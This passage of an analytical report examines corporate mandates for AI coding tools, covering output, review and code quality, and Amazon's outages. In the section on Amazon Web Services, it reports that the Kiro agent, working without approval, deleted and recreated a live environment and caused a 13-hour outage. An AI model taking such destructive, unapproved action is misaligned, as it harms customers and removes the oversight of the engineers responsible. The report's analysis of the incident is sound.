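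If engineers were padding their output, there should be a flood of dependency updates, small clean-ups and documentation. He and colleagues classified pull requests by their titles, the standard prefixes on their commits and the names of their branches. Per developer, new features grew 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, while maintenance work and pull requests overall both grew 1.8 times. Since no named category grew more slowly than the total, the pull requests that fit none of them must have done so. This may partly be an artefact of AI tools writing more uniform titles than people do, which makes pull requests easier to classify. The growth in bug fixes is also ambiguous, because engineers may have been clearing an old backlog or repairing what they had just shipped.

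Longer hours played a part. The average developer was active on 14.1 days a month before the order and 15.2 in April 2026. Weekend activity rose from 0.29 to 0.59 days a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues calculate that extra days account for about a third of the jump when a developer starts using AI and about a fifth of the total gain. They call these upper limits, because each additional pull request leaves another timestamp and makes a developer look busier.

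However, a count of active days doesn't show whether each day got longer. The time between a developer's first and last recorded action averaged 4.7 hours before the order, and the model's estimate is 1.1 hours higher at April 2026 levels of AI use. Some of that increase again comes from having more timestamps, and some may come from people working into the evening. Pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5, more than an extra hour would explain, but the records don't measure how tired anyone was.

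Engineers may have gamed the target so little because it applied to the whole company, and one engineer gains little by inflating an average shared with hundreds of others.

### Who checked the extra changes

Engineers can also reach a target by checking less, and the review records changed a great deal after the order. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated reviewers took on much of the extra work, reviewing about 19% of pull requests before the order and 84% by the end of the study. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%.

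Much of the remaining human review also became less detailed. He and colleagues separated reviews with a written comment from silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts the change without writing anything. The share of pull requests with written human comments fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only silent approval stayed near 50%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows roughly what happened to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

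| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Written comments | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People therefore wrote comments on more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew much faster, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical change also got larger, so written human review per changed line must have fallen by more than the 46% per pull request that the table implies.

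A reviewer who silently approves a pull request may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or an automated reviewer may already have made the routine comments. But the behaviour of individual reviewers suggests that their time was limited. The median reviewer left written comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

Human-written and AI-written code both got less attention from reviewers. After June 2025, 82% of pull requests got an automated review, whether or not their author used AI that month. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled AI-created were just as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, but they didn't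 go through more rounds of correction. Reviewers seem to have needed more time to be satisfied with AI-written code.

Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours during 2025 and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped careful human review. Late in the period, the company also began to merge some changes with only automated approval.

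Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but not all of the gain showed up in the firms' output. With agents, review took longer, reviewers commented more and a larger share of changes needed revision. At the company that ordered its engineers to double output, by contrast, the number of review rounds stayed flat. One possible reason is that fewer people there were reading closely enough to ask for changes, though differences in tools or code could also explain it.

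### Whether automated reviewers can take over

Less human review matters little if automated reviewers catch what people used to catch. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested this on 1,000 past changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found only afterwards. An AI agent reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and a panel of three models judged whether the agent's five most serious comments identified the known bug.

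The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that surfaced after the merge. Suppose, as in the benchmark, that developers introduce 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 50 of them. The agent alone would catch about 72, including 40 of those 50 and 32 that people missed. People and the agent together would catch about 82. On these numbers, adding an automated reviewer to human review helps a lot, but then removing the human reviewers would let through ten more of every 100 bugs.

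The company switched from human to automated review with weaker tools. In February 2026, when most of the switch had already happened, the best agent in the same test found only 47.7% of the bugs, fewer than the human reviewers in this example. The agents also did much worse on 800 changes from one large company's private code, where spotting the bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. They struggled with large changes that touched many kinds of files, and pull requests at the company that ordered the doubling were growing.

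The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't count false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. It also leaves out other things people do in review, such as questioning a design or learning how a colleague's code works. Yang and colleagues recommend scaling both human and automated effort to the complexity of each change.

Meta built a similar system. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, the typical human-submitted change roughly doubled in size, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta now scores each change for its risk of causing an incident. Low-risk changes go to an AI reviewer, which can approve a change only if it is highly confident and every part falls into a safe category, such as deleting unused code. Riskier changes go to people.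 An automated source of changes that has caused an incident in the past 60 days is not eligible for AI review.

The system has merged more than 331,000 changes. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. This is much weaker evidence for automated review than it seems, because the system is designed to receive the safest changes. In one of the paper's examples, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes cause incidents at six times the average rate (60 ÷ 10) and the rest at 0.44 times (40 ÷ 90), so the unflagged changes are more than 13 times safer before any review. All the researchers work for Meta.

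The system does show that a large company can decide in advance which changes people may stop reading. Such rules seem to be rare. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, sponsored the survey.

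### Rates and counts of reverts

Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company that ordered the doubling, and adopting AI did not raise the share of reverts among a developer's own pull requests. If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, engineers should have had to revert more of them. He and colleagues reasonably read the revert data as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

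The share of changes that are reverted indicates whether the average change is as safe as before, but how often something goes wrong also depends on how many changes are merged. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them, it has 20 reverts. If it increases its output to 3,100 changes and reverts the same share, it has 62, all of which affect the engineers on call and customers who use the product every day. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold at April 2026 levels of AI use, and since the company also had about 50% more developers, its total probably doubled. Whether the additional reverts were justified depends on what the additional changes were worth to customers, which the records don't include.

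Several things can lower the share of changes that are reverted without improving the code. Reverts come after the changes they undo, so when the number of changes is growing, each month's reverts relate to an earlier, smaller batch. If engineers always revert 2% of changes a month later, and volume grows by 10% a month, the measured share is only 1.8%. AI also makes fixes quicker to write, so an engineer who finds a fault may now repair it instead of reverting the whole change. The 2.6-fold growth in bug-fix pull requests is consistent with that, but equally consistent with engineers clearing a backlog.

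Another problem is that the measure counts each revert against the developer who submits it, so an engineer who undoes a colleague's faulty change raises her own revert share, not the colleague's. The study's findings about individual developers therefore don't show whether someone who adopts AI writes changes that others have to undo more often.

He and colleagues tried to catch less obvious defects by checking whether authors had to fix their own work soon afterwards. Within seven days of merging a pull request labelled AI-created, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after their other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with fixes. The test is imprecise, because authors opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of all merged changes,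 and most of those fixes presumably had nothing to do with the change. It also doesn't count fixes made by colleagues.

The proportion of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as nearly stable. But volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the company now discards about 46 pull requests for every nine it used to discard. Discarding a pull request wastes little time if a machine wrote the code in ten minutes, unless someone has already spent half an hour reviewing it.

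### What the order itself did

The order also covered developers who never used AI, so the month terms remove the effect of its pressure from the estimate but don't measure it. If the target had led everyone to open 10% more pull requests by splitting their work, the estimated effect of AI would include only a developer's increase beyond that 10%. The 1.46 therefore describes AI use at a company under a mandate, and the records include no similar company without one for comparison.

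The order rewarded merged pull requests and set no goal for review, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that engineers would pay less attention to reviewing. Human review did drop, but it could also have dropped if the company had adopted AI freely, tripled its output and run out of reviewers. The data can't separate the two explanations here either.

The order may have worked mainly by getting engineers to start using AI. Many more developers began using it after June 2025, and if the email prompted them to, it caused part of their later gain. But the company introduced Claude Code at about the same time, and He and colleagues cannot tell whether the engineers responded to the target or to a better tool. At Microsoft, command-line agents spread quickly where colleagues and managers already used them, which suggests that some engineers at this company would have started without the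 order.

He and colleagues present the company as a near-best case, and their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. The company is young and keen on AI, has many new repositories, and let engineers spend as much on the tools as they liked. A bank with thirty-year-old code and a monthly token allowance would probably gain less, since the gain in older repositories was small even at this company. The data stop when code is merged, so they don't cover deployments, incidents or customer use. They also end ten months after the order, which is barely enough time for problems that build up slowly in the code to appear.

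## Code quality in repositories and delivery data

The share of changes reverted stayed flat at the company that doubled its output, but this leaves much of the quality question open. Studies of thousands of public repositories found more warnings and more complicated code in projects that adopted AI tools, and one vendor found more bugs in its corporate customers' records. Much of the increase seems to come from having more code. Most of this evidence is about open-source projects, where volunteers usually have no manager ordering them to use AI, so it bears on the effects of the tools but hardly on those of mandates.

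### What the measures count

If an agent writes the code for the refund page, a static analyser can check that code against a list of rules, without running it, and issue a warning for each breach. Some warnings concern code smells, such as an unused variable, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Others concern correctness, such as a reference to a variable that doesn't exist, or security, such as a database query built from text that a user typed. Static analysers won't detect that the page uses yesterday's exchange rate.

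Complexity scores estimate how hard code is to follow. Cognitive complexity, the version most of these studies use, adds a point for each condition or loop, plus one for each level of nesting around it. Three conditions in a row score 3, while three nested inside each other score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A high score may mean that the agent wrote convoluted code, or that the task itself, such as handling refunds, has many special cases.

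| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | Breaches of coding rules | Includes false alarms and trivia, and totals grow with the project |
| Complexity | Conditions and loops, weighted by nesting | Rises when the problem is harder, and totals grow with the project |
| Duplication | Share of lines that repeat elsewhere in the code | Misses the same logic written in different words |
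| Churn | Lines deleted or rewritten, often relative to lines added | Looks the same whether people repair new code or clean up old code |
| Rework | Commits added to a pull request after its author submits it | May mean worse code or more careful review |
| Bugs | Faults that someone reported | Depends on how many people use the software and bother to report |
| Incidents | Failures that need an urgent response | Rare, and each company decides what qualifies |

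Whether AI tools appear to improve or worsen code quality can depend on the measure. Farrag contrasts two studies. In a GitHub trial with 202 developers, Copilot improved readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness by 2.5% to 4.2%. The code-analytics company GitClear analysed 153 million changed lines and projected that churn would double by 2024. Both findings can be right, because a function can read well when it is written and still need replacing a week later.

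### Cursor in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers 806 GitHub projects whose developers had saved a Cursor configuration file, and treats the date of that file as the date of adoption. Most adopted between August 2024 and March 2025. The comparison group is 1,380 projects that never saved such a file but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity. The study applies difference-in-differences to monthly records up to August 2025.

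| Outcome per project | Average change after adopting Cursor | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, and commits rose by 55% that month and 14.5% the next. After two months both were back near their old level, but the warnings and complexity remained.

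Warnings and complexity in the table are totals for a whole project, so bigger projects usually have more of both. He, Miller and colleagues therefore ran a second model that accounts for code size over time. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Warnings seem to have increased with Cursor mostly because the amount of code did. The 9% figure is closer than 42% to the tool's own effect on complexity.

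The second model also estimates how much code complexity slows development. Its coefficient is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, so a project whose complexity doubles adds 39% fewer lines the next month (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61). The paper's text gives 64.5%, which is the result of the same calculation without the minus sign. By this estimate, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce a project's new lines by about 22%, while adopting Cursor multiplies them by 2.8 in the same model. The slowdown from technical debt is therefore too small to explain why the early gain vanished.

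He, Miller and colleagues suspect that many developers got excited about Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects kept some of the gain in speed in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration file, which is consistent with this explanation. However, people probably also edit configuration files more when they are busy with the project.

Volunteers can stop using a tool they dislike, but an engineer with a weekly usage target can't. He, Miller and colleagues suggest that company mandates might keep people using a tool despite their frustration, and that compulsory review and testing might catch problems that go unnoticed in volunteer projects. Half of the projects in their sample had three contributors or fewer. Both effects are plausible inside a company, but their data don't show which is larger.

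Many developers on the comparison projects presumably used Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025. It can't estimate the effect of using AI compared with using none.

### Faults that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed individual commits, because a project's total can't show which changes caused the problems. They collected 302,579 commits whose records named an AI tool, from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran the same analysers on the code just before and just after each commit, and attributed a warning to the AI only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed. Then they checked whether the warning remained in the project's latest version.

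About 9% of the commits introduced at least one warning, for a total of 484,366 warnings. The average was 1.6 per commit overall, but more than 17 among commits that introduced any. Code smells made up 89.3% of the warnings, correctness issues 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 warnings by hand and judged about 86% of them to be real.

AI commits also removed warnings, including 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed, and also added more correctness issues than they removed. Liu and colleagues think that smells follow simple patterns that a tool can fix, while fixing the other two kinds requires understanding what the program does. In Firecrawl, a popular project, an agent passed an undefined variable called "cache", which would crash the code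 whenever that part ran. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

Of the warnings that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the code at the end. The share was 21.3% for warnings less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. If maintainers worked steadily through a backlog, a smaller share of the older warnings should remain. This suggests that people fix a warning soon or not at all, though the older commits also came from earlier tools. The number of remaining warnings grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Most of that growth must come from the increase in AI commits, since the survival rate hardly depended on age.

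This study has no human baseline because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, and Liu and colleagues saw no reliable way to assemble a sample of purely human commits. People also write unused variables and leave them in the code for years. The 9% may therefore be better or worse than what the same developers would have done by hand, and the study is best read as a description of the kinds of faults AI commits leave behind.

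### Who repairs and reviews

Even if AI-written code is no worse per line, somebody has to read it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied who does, using the fact that Copilot's June 2021 preview officially supported only some programming languages. Python and JavaScript were among the five supported, while Java and C++ were not. Microsoft staff were among the few people with access to the preview. The study compared 1,660 open-source projects owned by Microsoft in the supported languages with 1,095 in other languages, for a year before and a year after the launch.

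In the supported languages, projects gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests. Rework rose by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests, which suggests that submissions needed slightly more fixing. Xu and colleagues call this technical debt, but a fault that the author repairs before the merge never enters the project's code.

Commits rose by 43.5% among the quarter of contributors who had been least active beforehand. Among the most active quarter, whom the study calls core contributors, commits fell by 19% and reviews rose by 6.5%. The study's own illustration puts this at about ten more reviews and 164 fewer commits a year for each core contributor. Extra reviewing could explain the whole drop only if each review took as long as sixteen commits, so most of the drop needs some other explanation, such as people changing jobs or combining their work into fewer commits. The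 finding that reviews shifted to core contributors is therefore sounder than the claim that this shift reduced their output. The study also concerns the very first version of autocomplete.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that autonomous agents had opened in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had comments only from other agents. This does not necessarily mean that people accept AI code without checking it.

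The results differ in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, where Duma and colleagues could compare the two under the same maintainers.

| Within the same projects | Opened by agents | Opened by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any review on record | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| At least one human took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed by humans only (share of reviewed) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
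| Human comments that gave an agent an instruction | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Humans took part in reviewing agents' and people's pull requests about equally often, so the 61% mostly reflects which projects receive agents' pull requests. Their comments differed, however. A quarter of those on agents' work were instructions to the agent, such as to fix a failing test. Excluding these and other commands to machines, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 pull requests from agents and 74 per 100 from people. Some of that gap may come from human authors replying to their reviewers, since agents' replies appear under their own names and don't count as human comments. Duma and colleagues also counted a silent approval as no review, and they did not adjust for the size of the changes.

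*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code. At the company that ordered its engineers to double output, AI-labelled changes went through no more rounds than others. Open-source maintainers have no obligation to a stranger's agent and can keep sending its work back, while a reviewer with a queue of colleagues' changes and a company-wide target has less freedom to do that.

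### Written instructions for agents

Averages don't show the difference between teams that prepare for coding agents and teams that simply switch them on. Teams can prepare by saving files with their code for agents to read, typically a few pages of plain text with coding standards and rules, such as never leaving unexplained numbers in the code. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked in *A Few Pages of Markdown* whether projects with such files suffered less when they adopted agents.

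They reused an earlier study's data on open-source projects that began to receive pull requests from agents and on matched comparison projects. They sorted the adopters by whether the code contained any instructions for AI in November 2025. Their main comparison covers projects in which agents were the first AI tool to leave a visible trace, so that earlier experience with AI wouldn't affect the results.

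| Change after adopting agents | No written instructions | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with instructions as in those without, even though the projects with instructions added more lines. If the instructions caused the difference, much of the harm from agents would come from how teams introduce them, and a manager could avoid that harm with an afternoon's work.

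The difference between the two complexity estimates could easily be chance. Both are imprecise, and the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error if they are treated as independent. The two groups share the same comparison projects, which makes the uncertainty somewhat smaller, but probably not by enough to rule out chance. Only 3.8% of the main group had saved their first instructions before the month in which they adopted agents, so the study can't show what happens when a team prepares first. Teams that write instructions may also review more strictly, test more or pay for better models, which could explain the difference. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues name all of these problems and present the result as a hypothesis.

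Companies seem to rarely prepare their repositories for AI. Two-thirds of 441 private repositories at 27 companies contained no instructions for AI, and teams never changed 73.8% of the existing instruction files after first saving them. A company could check for these files before setting a usage target, since the check is automatic and takes almost no effort. Even with instructions, code complexity rose by more than a quarter.

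### Bugs and incidents at companies

Open-source repositories rarely record what happens once software is running. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, has that information for its customers. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over two years. For each team, Faros calculated the percentage change from the two quarters in which the fewest people used AI to the two in which the most did.

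| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Lines deleted relative to lines added | +861% |

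The headline finding, that incidents per pull request more than tripled, doesn't fit with the other rows. If monthly incidents rose by 58% and incidents per pull request by 243%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half (1.58 ÷ 3.43 = 0.46), yet each developer merged 16% more of them. The two incident figures probably come from different sets of teams, or a few teams with very low starting numbers dominate one of them. Dividing the growth in monthly incidents by the growth in pull requests (1.58 ÷ 1.16) gives an increase of about 36% per pull request. The same calculation for bugs gives 33%, close to the 28.7% that Faros reports. An increase of about a third in faults per change is more believable than a tripling.

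Pull requests had 28.7% more bugs but were also 51.3% longer, so there were about 15% fewer bugs per changed line. This is a rough estimate based on averages, and agents write wordier code, which makes the per-line figure look better than it should. Still, it agrees with the Cursor study, where most of the extra warnings came with extra code. Faros says it hasn't yet adjusted its bug and incident figures for the size of changes.

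The 861% increase in churn is even harder to interpret. A team that used to delete 5 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 48. Faros offers three explanations, and its data can't separate them. The churn may be waste, if developers are throwing away AI code that didn't work. It may also be useful work, if they are replacing old systems that nobody had time to touch, or going back sooner to polish work they were never happy with.

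The larger weakness is that Faros has no untreated comparison group. AI use rose almost everywhere over these two years, so for most teams the quarters of highest use must also be the most recent ones. The estimated effect of AI therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed over the same period, such as layoffs, growth in customers or a new system that logs more incidents. Faros also reported only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out whatever stayed the same. It has a commercial interest in the result too, because its recommendations include building a "context engine" for AI agents and gaining better visibility into engineering work, which it sells. These problems don't make the figures false, but the figures are correlations and don't establish that AI caused the changes.

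The Faros data have one advantage over the open-source studies, which is that at least some of the teams adopted AI under pressure. The share of developers with a licence for an AI tool stayed flat while weekly use climbed, and Faros attributes this to companies pushing people who had access but weren't using it. Faros doesn't compare pushed teams with willing ones, so its data don't isolate the effect of mandates. It reports that organisations with strong engineering practices before AI deteriorated as much as the others, contrary to DORA's survey-based research.

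### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

The share of agents' pull requests that maintainers merge is another measure of quality, because maintainers can judge things that analysers miss, such as whether a change fits the rest of the code. He, Miller and colleagues cite a study of 567 pull requests generated with Claude Code, in which maintainers merged 83.8%. According to Liu and colleagues, many of them needed human revision first, so the figure reflects the work of both the agent and the people who corrected it.

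Nearly all the measurements in these studies are of tools that newer models have overtaken, and current agents may need less correction. Engineers at a company with an output target must still find time for whatever correction remains.

### Why revert rates can stay flat

At the company that doubled its output, the share of reverted changes fell slightly. In open source, warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%. Reverts measure something different from warnings and complexity, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

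Nearly nine in ten of the warnings that Liu and colleagues found were smells, which cause no failures. Revert counts therefore miss problems such as unused variables and tangled functions that give the right answer. Tangled code causes trouble when somebody has to change it, and the company's records may end too soon to show those later changes. *Echoes of AI* tested whether developers struggle to extend AI-assisted code and found no clear penalty, but on a very small application.

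The two sets of figures also have different denominators. Suppose a project has 100,000 lines, 1,000 warnings and a revert share of 2%, and AI helps its developers grow it to 130,000 lines without changing the quality of the code. Warnings rise by 30% to 1,300, while the revert share stays at 2%. A researcher who counted warnings would report that quality had declined, and one who used the revert share would report no change.

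The setting also matters. By the end, automated reviewers were checking most of the company's pull requests, and its engineers were professionals who would have to keep working with the code. Many of the open-source projects had only one or two contributors, with nobody else to object to their changes.

In that invented project, the tool's code was as clean as the code the project's developers wrote, but they still had 300 more warnings to deal with. An output target directly increases the amount of code, so it adds to that work even if the AI code is just as clean.

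## Company incidents and the retreat from usage targets

Accounts of individual incidents can sometimes show how a failure happened and whether an order to use AI played any part in it, which averages over thousands of pull requests can't. The most discussed incidents happened at Amazon, which had a target for AI use. Between December 2025 and March 2026, it had several failures that reporters linked to AI tools, though Amazon disputes most of those links. Later in 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies began to rein in the heavy AI use they had encouraged.

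### Amazon's target

Amazon released Kiro, its AI coding agent, in July 2025 and sells it by subscription. In an internal memo that November, Amazon told engineers it would keep supporting the tools they already used but did not plan to support more from other companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the target could rise as more developers adopted the tools. Managers tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

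An engineer can meet a once-a-week usage target by asking the tool one question every Monday, so the target alone gives engineers no reason to let an agent work unsupervised on a live system. A heavy workload might give them one. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reports that people in a staff group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, discussed the stress of AI-driven work. Amazon maintained that it wants AI to support engineers, not replace them.

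### The December interruption at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, went down for 13 hours. According to a February 2026 Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter and was summarised by GeekWire, engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes by itself. The agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages linked to AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable".

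Amazon publicly attributed the interruption to user error, not AI. Someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions under which a person or program acts, and Amazon argued the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it.

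Amazon and the newspaper's sources both blamed permissions, and Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. The sources said that Kiro had the same permissions as human workers, but that its changes didn't need the approval that human workers' changes normally need. An AWS spokesperson told TechRadar that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, so someone had probably approved the deletion or configured Kiro not to ask. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

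"User error" is therefore a fair but incomplete description. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, though few would have chosen to. The mistake was giving an agent those permissions without a second person checking, and that mistake becomes easier to make as agents do more of the work.

Amazon also called it "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was only about which division had the incident.

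### The March outages on the retail site

Amazon's shopping site runs separately from the cloud service involved in December. The site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Two are known in some detail. The figures for lost orders come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised.

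| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No checkout, prices or account details for almost six hours |
| Reported damage | 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders | 6.3 million lost orders |
| Cause in the internal documents | Partly Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant | A change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process |

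On 10 March, the retail site's technology managers discussed the failures at their weekly meeting. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and the later one left out the reference to AI. According to CNBC's account of the documents, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, also wrote that the company had not fully established good practices and safeguards for generative AI.

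The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

Amazon said in a statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. Amazon added that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, that AWS was not involved, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first claims.

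Amazon still tightened its rules. Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, and said it would add "controlled friction" to changes there. Engineers working on these systems needed two people to review each change and had to use an internal tool for documentation and approval. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports both the reset and the company's denial. The two are compatible if the new rules covered every change to those systems, whether a person or AI wrote it. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes alone, because engineers would have to declare their use of AI and would have a reason not to.

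AI appears to have caused the smaller share of Amazon's lost orders that week. The 2 March outage, probably the one that Amazon attributed to bad AI advice, accounts for about 2% of the orders reported lost in the two outages (120,000 of 6.42 million). The other 98% were lost because of a change that bypassed the approval process, and none of the reports explains why an engineer bypassed it. Haste would fit the theory that engineers take shortcuts under deadlines, but nobody has published evidence that it was the reason.

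### Other explanations for the failures

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Developers told the Financial Times that critical incidents had become more frequent since the cuts, while Amazon denied any connection, as heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reports. Treadwell dated the trend to the third quarter of 2025, before the October layoffs, so the cuts can't have started it, although they may have made it worse.

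Kiro also came out that quarter, but the timing is suggestive but weak evidence, because many other things change at a company of Amazon's size in three months. Large outages also happen without AI agents. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS failure disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

The volume of code may also matter. According to NDTV, AI had let Amazon's engineers ship more code, which caused problems in the ordinary review process. The company that ordered its engineers to double output had a similar problem, a shortage of reviewers. If review was the weak point at Amazon, the tools, the staff cuts and any pressure to deliver would all have strained it, and no outsider could separate their effects from a handful of outages.

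Amazon also hasn't reported what share of its changes were AI-assisted, so its count of one AI-assisted incident in four doesn't show whether AI made changes riskier. If AI helped with half of all changes and made none of them riskier, four incidents would include two AI-assisted ones on average, and one or none about 31% of the time. Amazon's count would then be unremarkable. But if AI helped with only a tenth of the changes, one in four would be two and a half times its share. Amazon would have to report how many changes AI assisted and how many of those failed. Even those figures would miss the wiki case, in which the AI only gave advice.

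Both sides of the dispute may be biased. Anonymous employees may be angry about layoffs or about having to use AI, and reporters hear from the people who want to talk. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service that failed, and is spending heavily on AI infrastructure. The internal documents are better evidence because their writers were trying to fix the site and did not expect to be quoted, but a line about AI disappeared from one of them between versions. A manager might have deleted it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

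The Amazon case shows that coding agents and AI advice can contribute to real failures when permissions and approvals are loose. It provides very little evidence about the effects of the 80% target. Nobody has reported that an engineer used Kiro in December, or followed the AI's advice in March, to meet that target. The security consultant Lukasz Olejnik, who commented on the March outages, told Rogelberg that he was arguing against "speed for its own sake", not against deploying AI. That concern applies more to an output target than to a weekly minimum for AI use.

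### Leaderboards and tokenmaxxing

Evidence of how engineers respond to a usage measure is more direct, because some of them admitted gaming it. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were giving AI agents pointless tasks to raise their own rank on Kirorank, an internal leaderboard that scored their activity on Kiro. Amazon shut the leaderboard down that month. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The Miami Herald reports that a company spokesperson described Kirorank as an informal tracker that a group of employees had created.

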